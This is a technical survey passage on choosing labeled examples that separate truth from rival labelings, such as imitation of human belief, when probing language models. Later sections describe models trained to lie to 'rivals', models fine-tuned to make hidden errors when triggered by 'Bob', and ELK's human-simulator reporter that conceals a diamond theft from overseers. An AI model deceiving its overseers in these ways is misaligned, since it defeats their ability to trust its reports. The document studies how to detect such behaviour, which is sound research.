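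Golovin and colleagues instead count the pairs of copies that belong to different groups. An answer breaks up a pair if it removes at least one member, and they next ask the question expected to break up the greatest total weight of pairs. The question about the lone copy breaks up all 99 pairs whatever the answer, while any other question breaks up about two on average. They prove that this rule needs, on average, at most 2 ln(1/π_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where π_min is now the smallest weight of any copy. The proof allows for related mistakes, but the researcher must specify in advance how likely each pattern of mistakes is.

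### Searching again with the anchors fixed

Reweighting can only rank labelings that are already on the list. Anchors can also guide a new search. Qiu and colleagues give a score that combines labels with coherence:

score = share of anchors matched − √((2D + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

N is the number of anchors, and D is the negative of the labeling's coherence, so a less coherent labeling gets a larger penalty. D is also the number of bits needed to describe the labeling using the model's predictions. If the researcher draws the anchors at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every labeling's accuracy on the whole pool is at least its score.

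With few anchors, the penalty outweighs the anchor matches. If one labeling has D = 20, another has D = 60, and δ is 5%, the penalties with 100 anchors are 0.48 and 0.79, so the less coherent labeling wins only if it matches at least 32 more anchors. With ten anchors the penalties are 1.51 and 2.51, and it would have to match all ten while the other matched none. Both scores would then be negative, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee also doesn't cover anchors that the researcher picked because the candidates disagree on them.

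Bayes' rule gives a more practical way to combine a few anchors with coherence, if we use the model's probability for each labeling as its starting weight. Each extra bit of coherence then doubles a labeling's odds. An anchor with a 20% error rate quadruples the odds of a labeling it agrees with against one it contradicts, which has the same effect as two bits of coherence. If Alice's labeling is 20 bits more coherent than the true one, the true labeling must match more than ten more anchors than Alice's does to become the more probable of the two.

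If the anchors are reliable, the simplest approach is to write their labels into the starting labeling of ICM or a Gibbs sampler and never let the program change them. Qiu and colleagues show that the coherence of a whole labeling equals the coherence of the anchors plus the coherence of the other labels given the anchors. The first term is the same for every labeling that fits the anchors, so the search only has to maximize the second, with the anchors in the prompt.

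Fixing an anchor doesn't force the other labels to follow it. After one anchor on a company text, the search might return Alice's labeling with a single exception. Suppose the model gives the exceptional label a probability of 1/64, which lowers the labeling's coherence score by six bits. If Alice's labeling starts 20 bits ahead of the true one and every exception lowers its score by the same amount, the true labeling becomes more coherent at the fourth such anchor. It would take more anchors if the model gave each further exception a higher probability.

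Qiu and colleagues warn of a related problem, that too many unlabeled examples can overwhelm the labeled ones. They suggest using comparable numbers of each, counting the relevant examples the model has already learned from as labeled. They base this on a conjecture that optimizing coherence with a model trained on the labels amounts to optimizing the score above, and they support the conjecture with a heuristic argument.

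### Spreading labels over a graph

Machine learning researchers were combining a few labels with a form of coherence two decades ago. Their methods treat examples as points in a graph and link similar ones. Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani (2003) fix the labeled examples at 1 for true or 0 for false and give every other example the average of its neighbors' values, weighted by similarity. In a chain of five examples with a true one at one end and a false one at the other, the three in between get 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

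The program chooses the next example by how much its label would reduce the expected number of mistakes. For an example with value *f*, the estimated probability that the predicted label is wrong is *f* or 1 − *f*, whichever is smaller. For each possible question, it adds up these probabilities after a "true" answer and after a "false" one, then averages the two totals.

Expected error minimization can favor an example that isn't the most uncertain. Suppose statement X has one true and one false neighbor, so its value is 0.5. Statement Y has two true neighbors and one false one, and nine more statements are linked only to Y, so Y and those nine all have a value of 2/3. The expected number of mistakes is 0.5 + 10 × 1/3 = 3.83. Labeling X reduces it to 3.33, while labeling Y reduces it to 0.5. *Graph-Based Active Learning* (2016) returned to this approach.

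A related method counts the links that join a true example to a false one, called the *cut*, and chooses the labeling with the smallest cut that fits all the anchors. *Active Semi-Supervised Learning using Submodular Functions* (2012) builds on a bound for this method:

number of wrong labels ≤ 2Φ / Ψ

Φ is the cut of the true labeling. Ψ is the smallest ratio of links leaving a group to examples in the group, over all possible groups of unlabeled examples.

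The group of examples that the method labels wrongly contains no anchors, because both the chosen labeling and the true one fit the anchors. Every link that leaves the group joins opposite labels in exactly one of the two labelings. Each labeling has a cut of at most Φ, so at most 2Φ links leave the group. At least Ψ links leave it per example, so the group contains at most 2Φ/Ψ examples.

Anchors that make Ψ large therefore tighten the bound. Suppose eight unlabeled examples are all linked to one another but have only one link to the rest of the graph, which makes Ψ = 1/8. If Φ = 1, the bound allows up to 16 wrong labels. Labeling one of the eight raises the group's ratio to at least 1, and if no other group has a lower ratio, the bound falls to two. The labels in such an isolated group can switch from true to false with little loss of coherence, as those of the company texts do between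 the truth and Alice's labeling, so a good place for an anchor is inside the largest such group.

*S2* (2015) chooses examples one at a time to find the links that join examples with different labels. It repeatedly labels the midpoint of the shortest path between an example labeled true and one labeled false, much like a binary search.

These methods are fast because their measure of coherence is simple, but that measure works poorly for statements. "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" are similar sentences, so a similarity graph tends to give them the same label, while ICM's consistency rule would give them opposite labels. The averaged values also don't show which labels go together. If 500 company texts each have a value of 0.5, the cause could be one dispute or 500 separate ones.

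### Looking for a rival on purpose

The graph bound suggests a loop for language models that alternates between searching and labeling:

1. Search for the most coherent labeling that fits all the anchors. Call it the leader.
2. Pick an unlabeled example, fix its label to the opposite of the leader's, and search again with the anchors still fixed. Repeat this for several examples and keep the most coherent result as the rival.
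3. Label an example on which the leader and the rival disagree.
4. Add the answer to the anchors and return to step 1. Stop when every rival is much less coherent than the leader.

Suppose the album text is the only anchor so far and Alice's labeling is in the lead. Forcing one company text to its correct label makes the correct labels for other company texts more predictable, so the search may find the correct labeling. The researcher then labels a company text, which rules out Alice's labeling. If the candidates had been a fixed list of only Alice's labeling and its flip, only Alice's labeling would have remained after the album text, leaving no disagreement for another label to settle.

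The search in step 2 may also return the leader with only the forced label changed. The researcher should ignore such trivial rivals and require that a rival differ from the leader on several related examples. Reaching the stopping point means only that the search found no strong rival, and a weak search will reach it early.

The most similar published method is the algorithm in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*. For each new example, the program finds the candidate with the lowest error on the labels collected so far, then the best candidate that gives this example the opposite label. If the gap between their error rates is small, it always requests the label. For larger gaps, the probability of a request falls as the gap grows. With the settings that Beygelzimer and colleagues used in experiments, it would always request a label for the 1,000th example if the gap were below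 0.29, and 41% of the time if the gap were 0.5. The candidates in those experiments were decision trees, and instead of searching for the second candidate, the program changed the label at the point in the first tree that classified the example.

The loop combines published parts. The score for labels plus coherence comes from Qiu and colleagues, the search for a coherent labeling that fits fixed anchors comes from work on graphs, and the forced rival comes from Beygelzimer and colleagues, who compare candidates by their errors on labels. The new combination uses a language model's coherence to find the rival, then uses that rival to choose the anchor. The guarantees for the separate parts don't cover this combination.

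### When every candidate makes mistakes

*Agnostic* active learning drops the assumption that some candidate is completely right and looks for the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Suppose probe A is wrong on 8% of a pool and probe B on 9%, and they disagree on 5%. A must then be wrong on 40% of the disputed examples and B on 60%.

Nowak proposes labeling a random sample of the disputed examples and keeping the candidate with fewer errors on them. The chance of keeping the worse candidate is below exp(−*m*d²/2), where *m* is the number of labels and *d* is the difference between the two error rates on disputed examples. Here *d* is 0.2, so 150 labels bring that chance below 5%. A random sample of the whole pool would need about 3,000 labels to include 150 disputed examples.

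Nowak also uses this comparison as a safeguard. The researcher uses a third of the labels on the halving rule and a third on random examples, and takes the best candidate from each. The researcher then uses the last third on random examples where these two candidates disagree. With *n* labels, the winner's expected error exceeds the better candidate's by at most √(3/*n*), even if the halving rule performed badly.

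Chosen anchors distort estimates of a candidate's accuracy. Judged only on disputed examples, A would appear to be wrong 40% of the time, although its error rate on the whole pool is 8%. Beygelzimer and colleagues correct this with *importance weights*. The researcher gives each example a probability P above zero of being labeled, and counts each mistake 1/P times.

Suppose the pool has 1,000 examples. The researcher labels all 50 disputed ones and gives each of the other 950 a 4% chance of being labeled. Candidate A is wrong on 20 of the disputed examples and 60 of the others. On average, the researcher finds 20 + 2.4 mistakes in 88 labels, an error rate of about 25%. Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of being chosen gives (20 × 1 + 2.4 × 25)/1,000 = 8%, which is A's true error rate on the pool.

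The estimate is right on average but unstable, since each mistake on an undisputed example adds 2.5 percentage points to it. The comparison between A and B is much steadier, because they share those mistakes and the researcher has labeled every example where they differ. A researcher who labels only disputed examples can still compare candidates but can't tell how accurate the winner is.

The weights also let the researcher reuse old anchors to score a labeling found later, which a loop must do if it keeps searching. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that without the weights, labels chosen to separate one set of candidates may be misleading about another.

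Their algorithm ends with a candidate about as accurate as the one the researcher would get by labeling every example the algorithm looked at. The expected number of labels is at most 2θν times the number of examples, plus smaller terms, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and ν is the best candidate's error rate. If θ is 2 and ν is 8%, the main term is 32% of the examples. If θ is still 2 but ν is 29%, CCS's average error rate, the main term exceeds 100%, and the bound no longer guarantees that the researcher labels fewer examples.

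### Asking for a counterexample

When every candidate makes the same mistake, no disputed example can reveal it. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) adds a different kind of question, called SEARCH. The researcher shows the trusted source all the remaining candidates and asks for an example they all get wrong, along with its correct label. If there is no such example, the source returns nothing.

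If only Alice's labeling remains, a SEARCH query could return a company text with its correct topic. This would show that the list of candidates lacks the wanted labeling and give the next search a useful anchor. People already do something similar when they build filters. An editor can report hate speech that slipped through, which is often much easier than labeling random posts to find an example.

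Their algorithm, LARCH, uses such counterexamples to decide when to consider more complicated rules:

1. Start with a very simple set of rules, such as the single rule "everything is false".
2. Ask for a counterexample to all the rules in the set that fit the labels so far.
3. If there is one, move to the simplest larger set that contains a rule fitting every label.
4. Label examples on which the remaining rules disagree until those rules are nearly the same, then return to step 2.

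LARCH stops when there is no counterexample and the remaining rules are accurate enough. Counterexamples help most with rare cases, such as a short interval between 0 and 1. The source supplies a number inside the interval right away, which reduces the number of labels needed for error ε from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). If the correct rule is three separate intervals and the target error is 1%, LARCH needs at most about ten SEARCH queries in addition to its ordinary labels.

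SEARCH can also replace any ordinary question. To learn whether statement 9 is true, the researcher can ask for a single counterexample to all the candidates that label it true. As long as the wanted labeling is on the list, the statement is true if the source finds nothing and false if it finds a counterexample, since that rules out all of those candidates.

These guarantees require the source to find a counterexample whenever one exists, but a person who reports none may have missed one. Beygelzimer and colleagues also assume that a counterexample's label always matches the best rule, even in versions of the algorithm that allow errors in ordinary labels. They consider this reasonable because the person chooses which example to report and can pick a clear-cut one. This works well for obvious hate speech, but less well when the remaining candidates all share a common misconception, because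 a person who shares it too would see no counterexample to report.

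## Constructing examples that separate truth from imitation

Asking people for counterexamples works only if they can think of one. When the pool has few examples on which the candidate labelings disagree, the researcher can also make some, using those labelings as a guide. The best-tested method comes from vision research, where scientists use it to find which neural network classifies images most like a person does.

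### Pushing two networks apart

Accurate image classifiers agree on nearly all ordinary test images, even if they work in different ways. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) gives the example of telling pets from wild animals. Owners photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with SLR cameras, so a network could tell the two apart by camera traces that people can't see. On ordinary photos, its answers would match those of a network that recognizes the animals.

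A *controversial stimulus* is an image that two networks confidently classify in different ways. Suppose networks A and B read handwritten digits, and we want an image that is a 7 for A and a 3 for B. Golan and colleagues give each image the score

c = min(p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7))

where p_A(7) is the probability network A assigns to the image containing a 7. The networks judge each digit separately, so they can find both digits in one image or neither, which is why the score also checks the digit each network shouldn't find. If A gives 0.95 to the 7 and 0.02 to the 3, and B gives 0.9 to the 3 and 0.1 to the 7, the score is 0.9. If B gave the 7 a probability of 0.8 as well, the score would drop to 0.2.

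The search for a high score has four steps:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score.
3. Adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising, and keep the image if it reaches at least 0.75.

The search can fail. If both networks associate exactly the same images with each digit, no controversial image exists.

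Nobody needs to know the right answer during the search. A person looks at the finished image once, and their answer counts against at least one of the networks, because the two networks disagree. It counts against both if the person sees some other digit or no digit.

In the first experiment, Golan and colleagues compared nine networks trained on MNIST. They used 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of networks, 720 in all, plus 100 ordinary test images. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The probabilities that correlated best with these ratings came from a network that learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. But the average of the other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than this network did.

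The second experiment used seven networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones, with new controversial images for the second group. The results were almost identical in both groups. The best-performing network was again one that had learned something about what images look like, as well as how to classify them.

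In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared controversial images with images chosen in two more conventional ways. They tested six networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently, for example to identify faces, categorize objects, or infer the settings of a 3D face generator from its images. Participants saw six pairs of computer-generated faces at a time and arranged the pairs on a line from "identical" to "maximally different". Thirty people worked through each of three sets of 72 pairs.

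- The random set paired faces drawn at random from the generator.
- The systematic set spaced the pairs evenly, from no difference to the largest difference allowed.
- For the controversial set, a program treated each network in turn as if it had produced the human judgments, and adjusted the faces to increase that network's lead over the best of the others.

Neither the random nor the systematic set identified a best network. On the controversial set, the network trained to recover the generator's settings predicted people's judgments significantly better than the other five did, and a second controversial set gave the same result. The systematic set shows that a test can be good by ordinary standards and still do little to distinguish the networks. People agreed closely with one another about it, and all six networks predicted their judgments almost as well as any network could. The winning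 network had an advantage because its training used the same face generator that made the test faces.

### From pixels to sentences

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) tests which of nine language models best predicts which of two sentences people think they are more likely to encounter. Because words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, a program replaced whole words in a real sentence, making it less probable under one model while keeping it at least as probable under another. For example, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which is less probable under ELECTRA and slightly more probable under GPT-2.

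One hundred people judged the sentence pairs. The nine models did about equally well on random pairs from Reddit. On real sentences selected because two models disagreed about them, GPT-2 beat every model except RoBERTa. The rewritten sentences separated the models further, and the three weakest had accuracy well below 50%.

The same approach works for rival labelings whose candidates output a probability that a statement is true. "True" and "false" are then the only two classes, so the score above reduces to

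c = min(p_A, 1 − p_B)

for a statement that A should call true and B false. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.8.

The candidates must be able to label statements outside the pool. To label a new statement with a probe, the researcher runs the statement through the model and applies the probe to the activations. A labeling found by ICM is only a list of labels, but the researcher can extend it by putting the labeled pool in the prompt and using the model's prediction for the new statement.

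### Separating truth from likely wording

Sometimes the researcher already suspects what the rival to truth is. It might be a feature that tracks how probable a text is, since true statements are often more probable than false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for statements that don't follow this pattern and found them by adding the word "not" to statements.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
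|---|---|
| "The city of [city] is in [country]" | +0.85 |
| The same with "not" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" | +0.95 |
| The same with "not" | −0.89 |

After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. A probe that tracks probable text should therefore do well on the plain statements and worse than chance on the negated ones.

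To check whether truth probes were only detecting probable wording, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely word fragment. These probes were accurate on the plain Spanish statements but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized much better, so they must have detected something besides probable wording.

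Negated statements are also useful as training data. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained only on plain statements about cities may partly learn "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. This feature agrees with the truth on plain statements but disagrees with it on negated ones, so training on both makes the probe less likely to rely on it. Adding the negated city statements improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes got better at other negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, proposes that whether a probe carries over to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe.

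Adding negated statements doesn't separate truth from imitation of what people believe. Someone who thinks Paris is in France also rejects the statement that it isn't, so truth and belief give the same label to each statement. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". In the discussion under a follow-up post, *How well do truth probes generalise*, Marks agreed that negation can separate true statements from likely ones, but not from ones people believe.

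### Truth and belief in a two-by-two table

We can find statements that separate truth from belief by starting with one misconception. Suppose a person believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra. One candidate labeling labels statements by whether they are true, and the other labels them as this person would.

| | Believed | Not believed |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Sydney is in Australia" (both candidates say true) | "Sydney isn't the capital of Australia" (truth: true; imitation: false) |
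| **False** | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (truth: false; imitation: true) | "Sydney isn't in Australia" (both candidates say false) |

Only the statements about the capital help choose between the two candidates. Negating a statement reverses both its truth and whether a consistent person believes it, which moves it diagonally across the table. Negating an uninformative statement, such as one about Paris, therefore gives another uninformative statement, while negating a disputed one, such as a misconception, gives a second disputed example.

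The researcher needs easy statements as well as disputed ones, as in the ten-statement example. If half of the statements are true and half are believed, the correlation between truth and belief is the share of statements on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. In a pool of 1,000 statements with 10 disputed ones, the correlation is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. With equal numbers of statements in all four combinations of truth and belief, it is 0. With only disputed statements, it is −1, so the truth labeling is the same as the imitation labeling with every label flipped.

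*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite, so the prescribed answer always matches the true bit with allies and never matches it with rivals. Jayabahu calls complete agreement, as with allies, *perfect aliasing*. No number of ally conversations can show whether a probe is tracking the truth or the prescribed answer.

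Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time, then trained probes to read the true bit from its activations. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of a 1 above a random example of a 0, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones at the model's last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit when the model lied, despite the first probe's low score.

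The second probe also had about twice as much training data, including labeled rival conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Training on ambiguous data doesn't always produce the wrong feature. The ally-only probe scored 0.815 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was.

### Finding believed falsehoods

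Common misconceptions are one source of disputed statements. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions that invite answers based on misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and finance. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, and many of its false answers repeated popular misconceptions.

The people tested gave truthful answers 94% of the time, though, so a labeling that imitated them would agree with the truth on nearly all of the questions. The researcher should therefore check who believes a statement before putting it in the believed column, because it is not enough that some people believe it.

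A survey can measure how widely a statement is believed. For *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024), researchers picked 50 TruthfulQA questions on which they expected opinions to vary, turned the answers into statements, and had 151 people rate their belief in them on a five-point scale. *TruthEval* (2024) sorts 885 statements into categories based partly on how many people accept them. It distinguishes misconceptions, which are false but believed by most people, from controversies, which have large numbers of people on each side. Because a controversy may have no settled answer, it makes a poor anchor even if the candidates disagree strongly about it.

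Testing on misconceptions can reveal differences between methods that don't show up on ordinary questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with two methods that judge correctness from a model's output. One asks the model how likely its answer is to be true, and the other measures how much its answers vary in meaning. The probes tied with both methods on standard questions but did far better on misconceptions chosen to mislead the model.

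A second source is a speaker who gets things wrong. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny language model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model learned to separate true from false because doing so helped it predict what came next. With text like this, tracking how reliable the author is would help just as much. To separate the two features, the researcher needs examples in which a reliable author makes a mistake or an unreliable one gets something right.

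Researchers can build such a speaker into the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the text. The researchers train probes on text without Bob, then test whether the probes still give the correct answer when Bob is present. This is close to the Alice experiment, except that the model itself has learned to make the errors.

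*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) fills in the whole two-by-two table for historical speakers, with 120 generated statements per cell for each of 15 characters. For example, Darwin probably believed the false claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. The main comparison is between false statements that the character would have believed and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so a difference in a probe's scores between them can't come from a difference in truth.

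Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a character lowered the probe's scores less for falsehoods that character would have believed, and this held for all 15 characters. After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on a character's answers, the probe scored believed falsehoods at 0.43 and truths the character would have accepted at 0.86, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning had raised the score for believed falsehoods by only 0.05, so the probe already scored them higher than ordinary falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is.

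The labels on disputed examples determine which concept a probe learns. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a dataset that places true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods, the researchers labeled the *true* statements as lies. By these labels, a probe that tracked only factual truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectations would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither cleanly.

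A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, but it had to treat false statements as honest whenever they followed that instruction. This makes sense for a lie detector. A researcher who wanted the factual truth could use the same examples but would have to reverse their labels.

### Language models that write the questions

A language model can write new cases much faster than a person can. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE). For up to five minutes, each person either labeled edge cases generated by GPT-4, answered its yes/no questions, or answered its open questions. GPT-4 then predicted that person's answers to new cases. The 388 participants answered questions about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to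 steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

In six of ten comparisons, GATE's predictions were better than those based on a description the participant had written. For articles, open questions also led to better predictions than labeling articles picked from a pool to cover a range of topics. The email task shows why concrete cases help. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". The written rule matched the participant's judgment on most addresses, so it took an unusual address to reveal the difference.

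GPT-4 had no list of candidates, only instructions to write an edge case that was informative and easy to answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues suggested that future work could choose questions by explicit disagreement. *BED-LLM* (2025) and *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) use a related idea, Bayesian experimental design, which chooses the question with the highest expected information.

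Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement among twelve leading models. They gave language models 150,000 pairs of values, such as business success and following instructions, and had them write requests that force a choice between the two, producing more than 410,000 scenarios. The twelve models responded to these scenarios, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each response favored each value. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores, a method they connect to query by committee. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

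The same filter would work for rival labelings:

1. Have a language model write many statements on subjects where the candidates might differ.
2. Let every candidate label them, and keep the statements with a high controversiality score.
3. Remove paraphrases, and choose a varied selection from the rest.
4. Add easy statements in similar wording, and send the whole set to the trusted source.

If only 2% of the new statements are disputed, writing 5,000 still gives 100 disputed statements. The other 4,900 use computing time but none of the trusted source's time.

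Disagreement can also be a sign that a question has no clear answer. Zhang and colleagues checked responses from five OpenAI models against the company's published rules for model behavior. All five responses were ambiguous or broke the rules in 1.1% of random scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. Many of these cases involved contradictory or vague rules. The three models that judged the responses agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. Filtering for disagreement can thus fill a set of anchors with questions that even a careful source can't answer, so the source needs to be able to reject a question.

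### Unnatural examples

The option to reject a question matters even more when examples are built by optimization. When Golan and colleagues optimized images to make two ordinary digit classifiers disagree, the results usually looked like meaningless noise to people. People could indicate this by giving every digit a low probability, which counted against both networks. If people had to label a meaningless statement true or false, their answer would always support one of the two candidates, even though it wouldn't be evidence for either.

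Sentences have the same problem. In the sentence study, people consistently preferred the original sentence to the rewritten one, even when the strongest models assigned the rewritten one at least as high a probability. This is a finding about the models, but it also means the optimization tends to produce sentences nobody would write. A probe's output on such sentences may be a poor guide to its output on normal ones.

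A researcher who chooses a network only by its performance on constructed images may pick one that does worse on ordinary images. The digit network with the best overall score predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits less well than the standard classifiers did. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a standard classifier also did best on ordinary photographs.

Real examples are therefore a better place to start. For sentences, selecting real ones that the models disagreed about was enough to reveal differences that random pairs had missed. If the pool has too few such examples, making small edits to real statements is less likely to produce nonsense than searching from scratch. Golan and colleagues also started their search from real digits instead of noise, and the same network still performed best.

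### New giveaways

Constructed examples can also contain a *giveaway*, a superficial feature that reveals the answer. In the two disputed statements about Sydney, the giveaway is the word "isn't", which appears only in the true one, so the rule "negated statements are true" labels both correctly. If a researcher built all the disputed statements this way and labeled nothing else, the anchors couldn't rule out this rule. Labeling "Sydney is in Australia" would rule it out, and so would labeling a disputed truth that has no negation, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

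Several surface features of TruthfulQA's answers also correlate with whether they are true. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of the benchmark's true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. If there are equal numbers of true and false answers, an answer that begins with a negation is true 81% of the time. True answers tend to be longer and more cautious too.

In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, so guessing would get 17% to 20% right. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% without seeing the question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post announcing a repaired version, explains that many of the answers were paraphrases of one another, so a model could find the correct one by picking the odd one out.

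For label-free methods, a cue that gives away the correct label can become a new rival labeling. "Cautious statements are true" is a consistent rule that a language model can easily pick up, so the rule could score well on mutual predictability. As some informal evidence of this, a reader commenting on *How does an LLM explain it’s unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?* points out that the model's explanation of its labels relied heavily on "nuanced" versus "exaggerated" wording. A set of misconceptions meant to separate truth from imitation could then end up selecting for a cautious tone.

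Language models leave their own patterns in the examples they write. Ying and colleagues warn that their model-written statements may contain subtle biases and spurious features. Zhang and colleagues noticed that each model had a recognizable style and wrote about certain topics more often, so they divided the writing among three models. Using several models makes the set more varied but doesn't remove patterns they all share.

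Randomization is more reliable where it is possible. In Jayabahu's game, the model answered with one of two letters. Each conversation used a new pair and randomly assigned them to 0 and 1, so the bit could not be predicted from the letter. For statements, the researcher can randomly vary length, tone and use of negation within each cell of the two-by-two table, then check the result by training a simple classifier on those features alone. If the classifier predicts the labels better than chance, its rule belongs on the list of candidates.

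### Rivals nobody thought of

Each of these constructions targets a particular alternative to truth. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements rule out likely wording, but not common belief. A search for controversial examples needs both candidate labelings as input, so it can only separate labelings we have already identified.

Even a carefully balanced design can miss a competing labeling. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may just be reading a copy of that digit. Labeling by the digit in the prompt gives the same answer as labeling by the truth in every conversation, whether with an ally or a rival, so mixing the two kinds of conversation can't separate these labelings. Jayabahu also tried versions in which the model had to infer the bit, but none of the models tested on them lied reliably enough to repeat the experiment.

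Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as varied as possible, but warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new kinds of deception. For anchors, it helps to include some ordinary examples chosen at random, because that choice doesn't depend on anyone's guess about the rivals, although such examples rarely rule out a rival that is close to the truth.

Misconceptions are also of limited use, because a question can enter a collection like TruthfulQA only after somebody has discovered that the popular answer is wrong. A labeling that imitates well-informed people would therefore match the truth on almost the whole collection. Separating that labeling from the truth would require statements that experts get wrong and a trusted source who knows better.

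## Who can label the disputed examples

So far the researcher has been able to get each anchor from a trusted source, but that source can't simply be the person if the remaining candidates are "what is true" and "what a person would say". These two labelings differ only where the person is wrong or doesn't know. If the person holds a misconception, their label favors "what a person would say", and if they don't know, their label is a guess that favors neither. Choosing anchors by disagreement makes this worse, because it selects the questions the person is least able to answer.

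### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, analyzes this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. A second part, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

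Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose a plan ends with a thief swapping the diamond for a convincing fake. The predictor's calculations must reflect the swap somehow, since the swap is why the video will still show a diamond. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". These reporters are rival labelings, but the developers have labeled only cases where people can see what happened. Both reporters give the same answers in those cases, so they have the same loss.

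When two labelings otherwise fit the data equally well, a single labeling mistake favors the wrong one. If a labeler takes a fake diamond for a real one, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets the lower loss. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that simulating a person is in some sense the correct way to predict these labels, because a person produced them.

### Mistakes that all favor the same rival

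Suppose a person labels 1,000 statements and gets 950 right. The truth and an imitation labeling disagree on 60 statements, and all 50 of the person's mistakes are among those 60. The person is then right on all 940 undisputed statements but on only 10 of the 60 disputed ones, or 17%. If the researcher used all 1,000 labels, the truth would match 950 and the imitation would match 990.

Using only a few disputed statements is no better. The table shows how often the truth would match more labels than the imitation did if the researcher chose disputed statements at random.

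| Disputed statements labeled | Chance that the truth matches more labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 9 | 0.4% |

More anchors make the choice worse. Reweighting the candidates doesn't help either, because if a researcher assumes a 5% error rate, each wrong label multiplies the odds in favor of the imitation by 19.

If the same 50 mistakes were spread evenly over the pool, the person would get 57 of the 60 disputed statements right, and a few anchors would be enough to identify the truth. Overall accuracy is 95% in both cases, so measuring it doesn't show which case applies. It gives only a lower limit on the labeler's accuracy on the disputed examples, which is 1 − *e*/*s* if a share *e* of all the labels is wrong and the candidates disagree on a share *s* of the pool.

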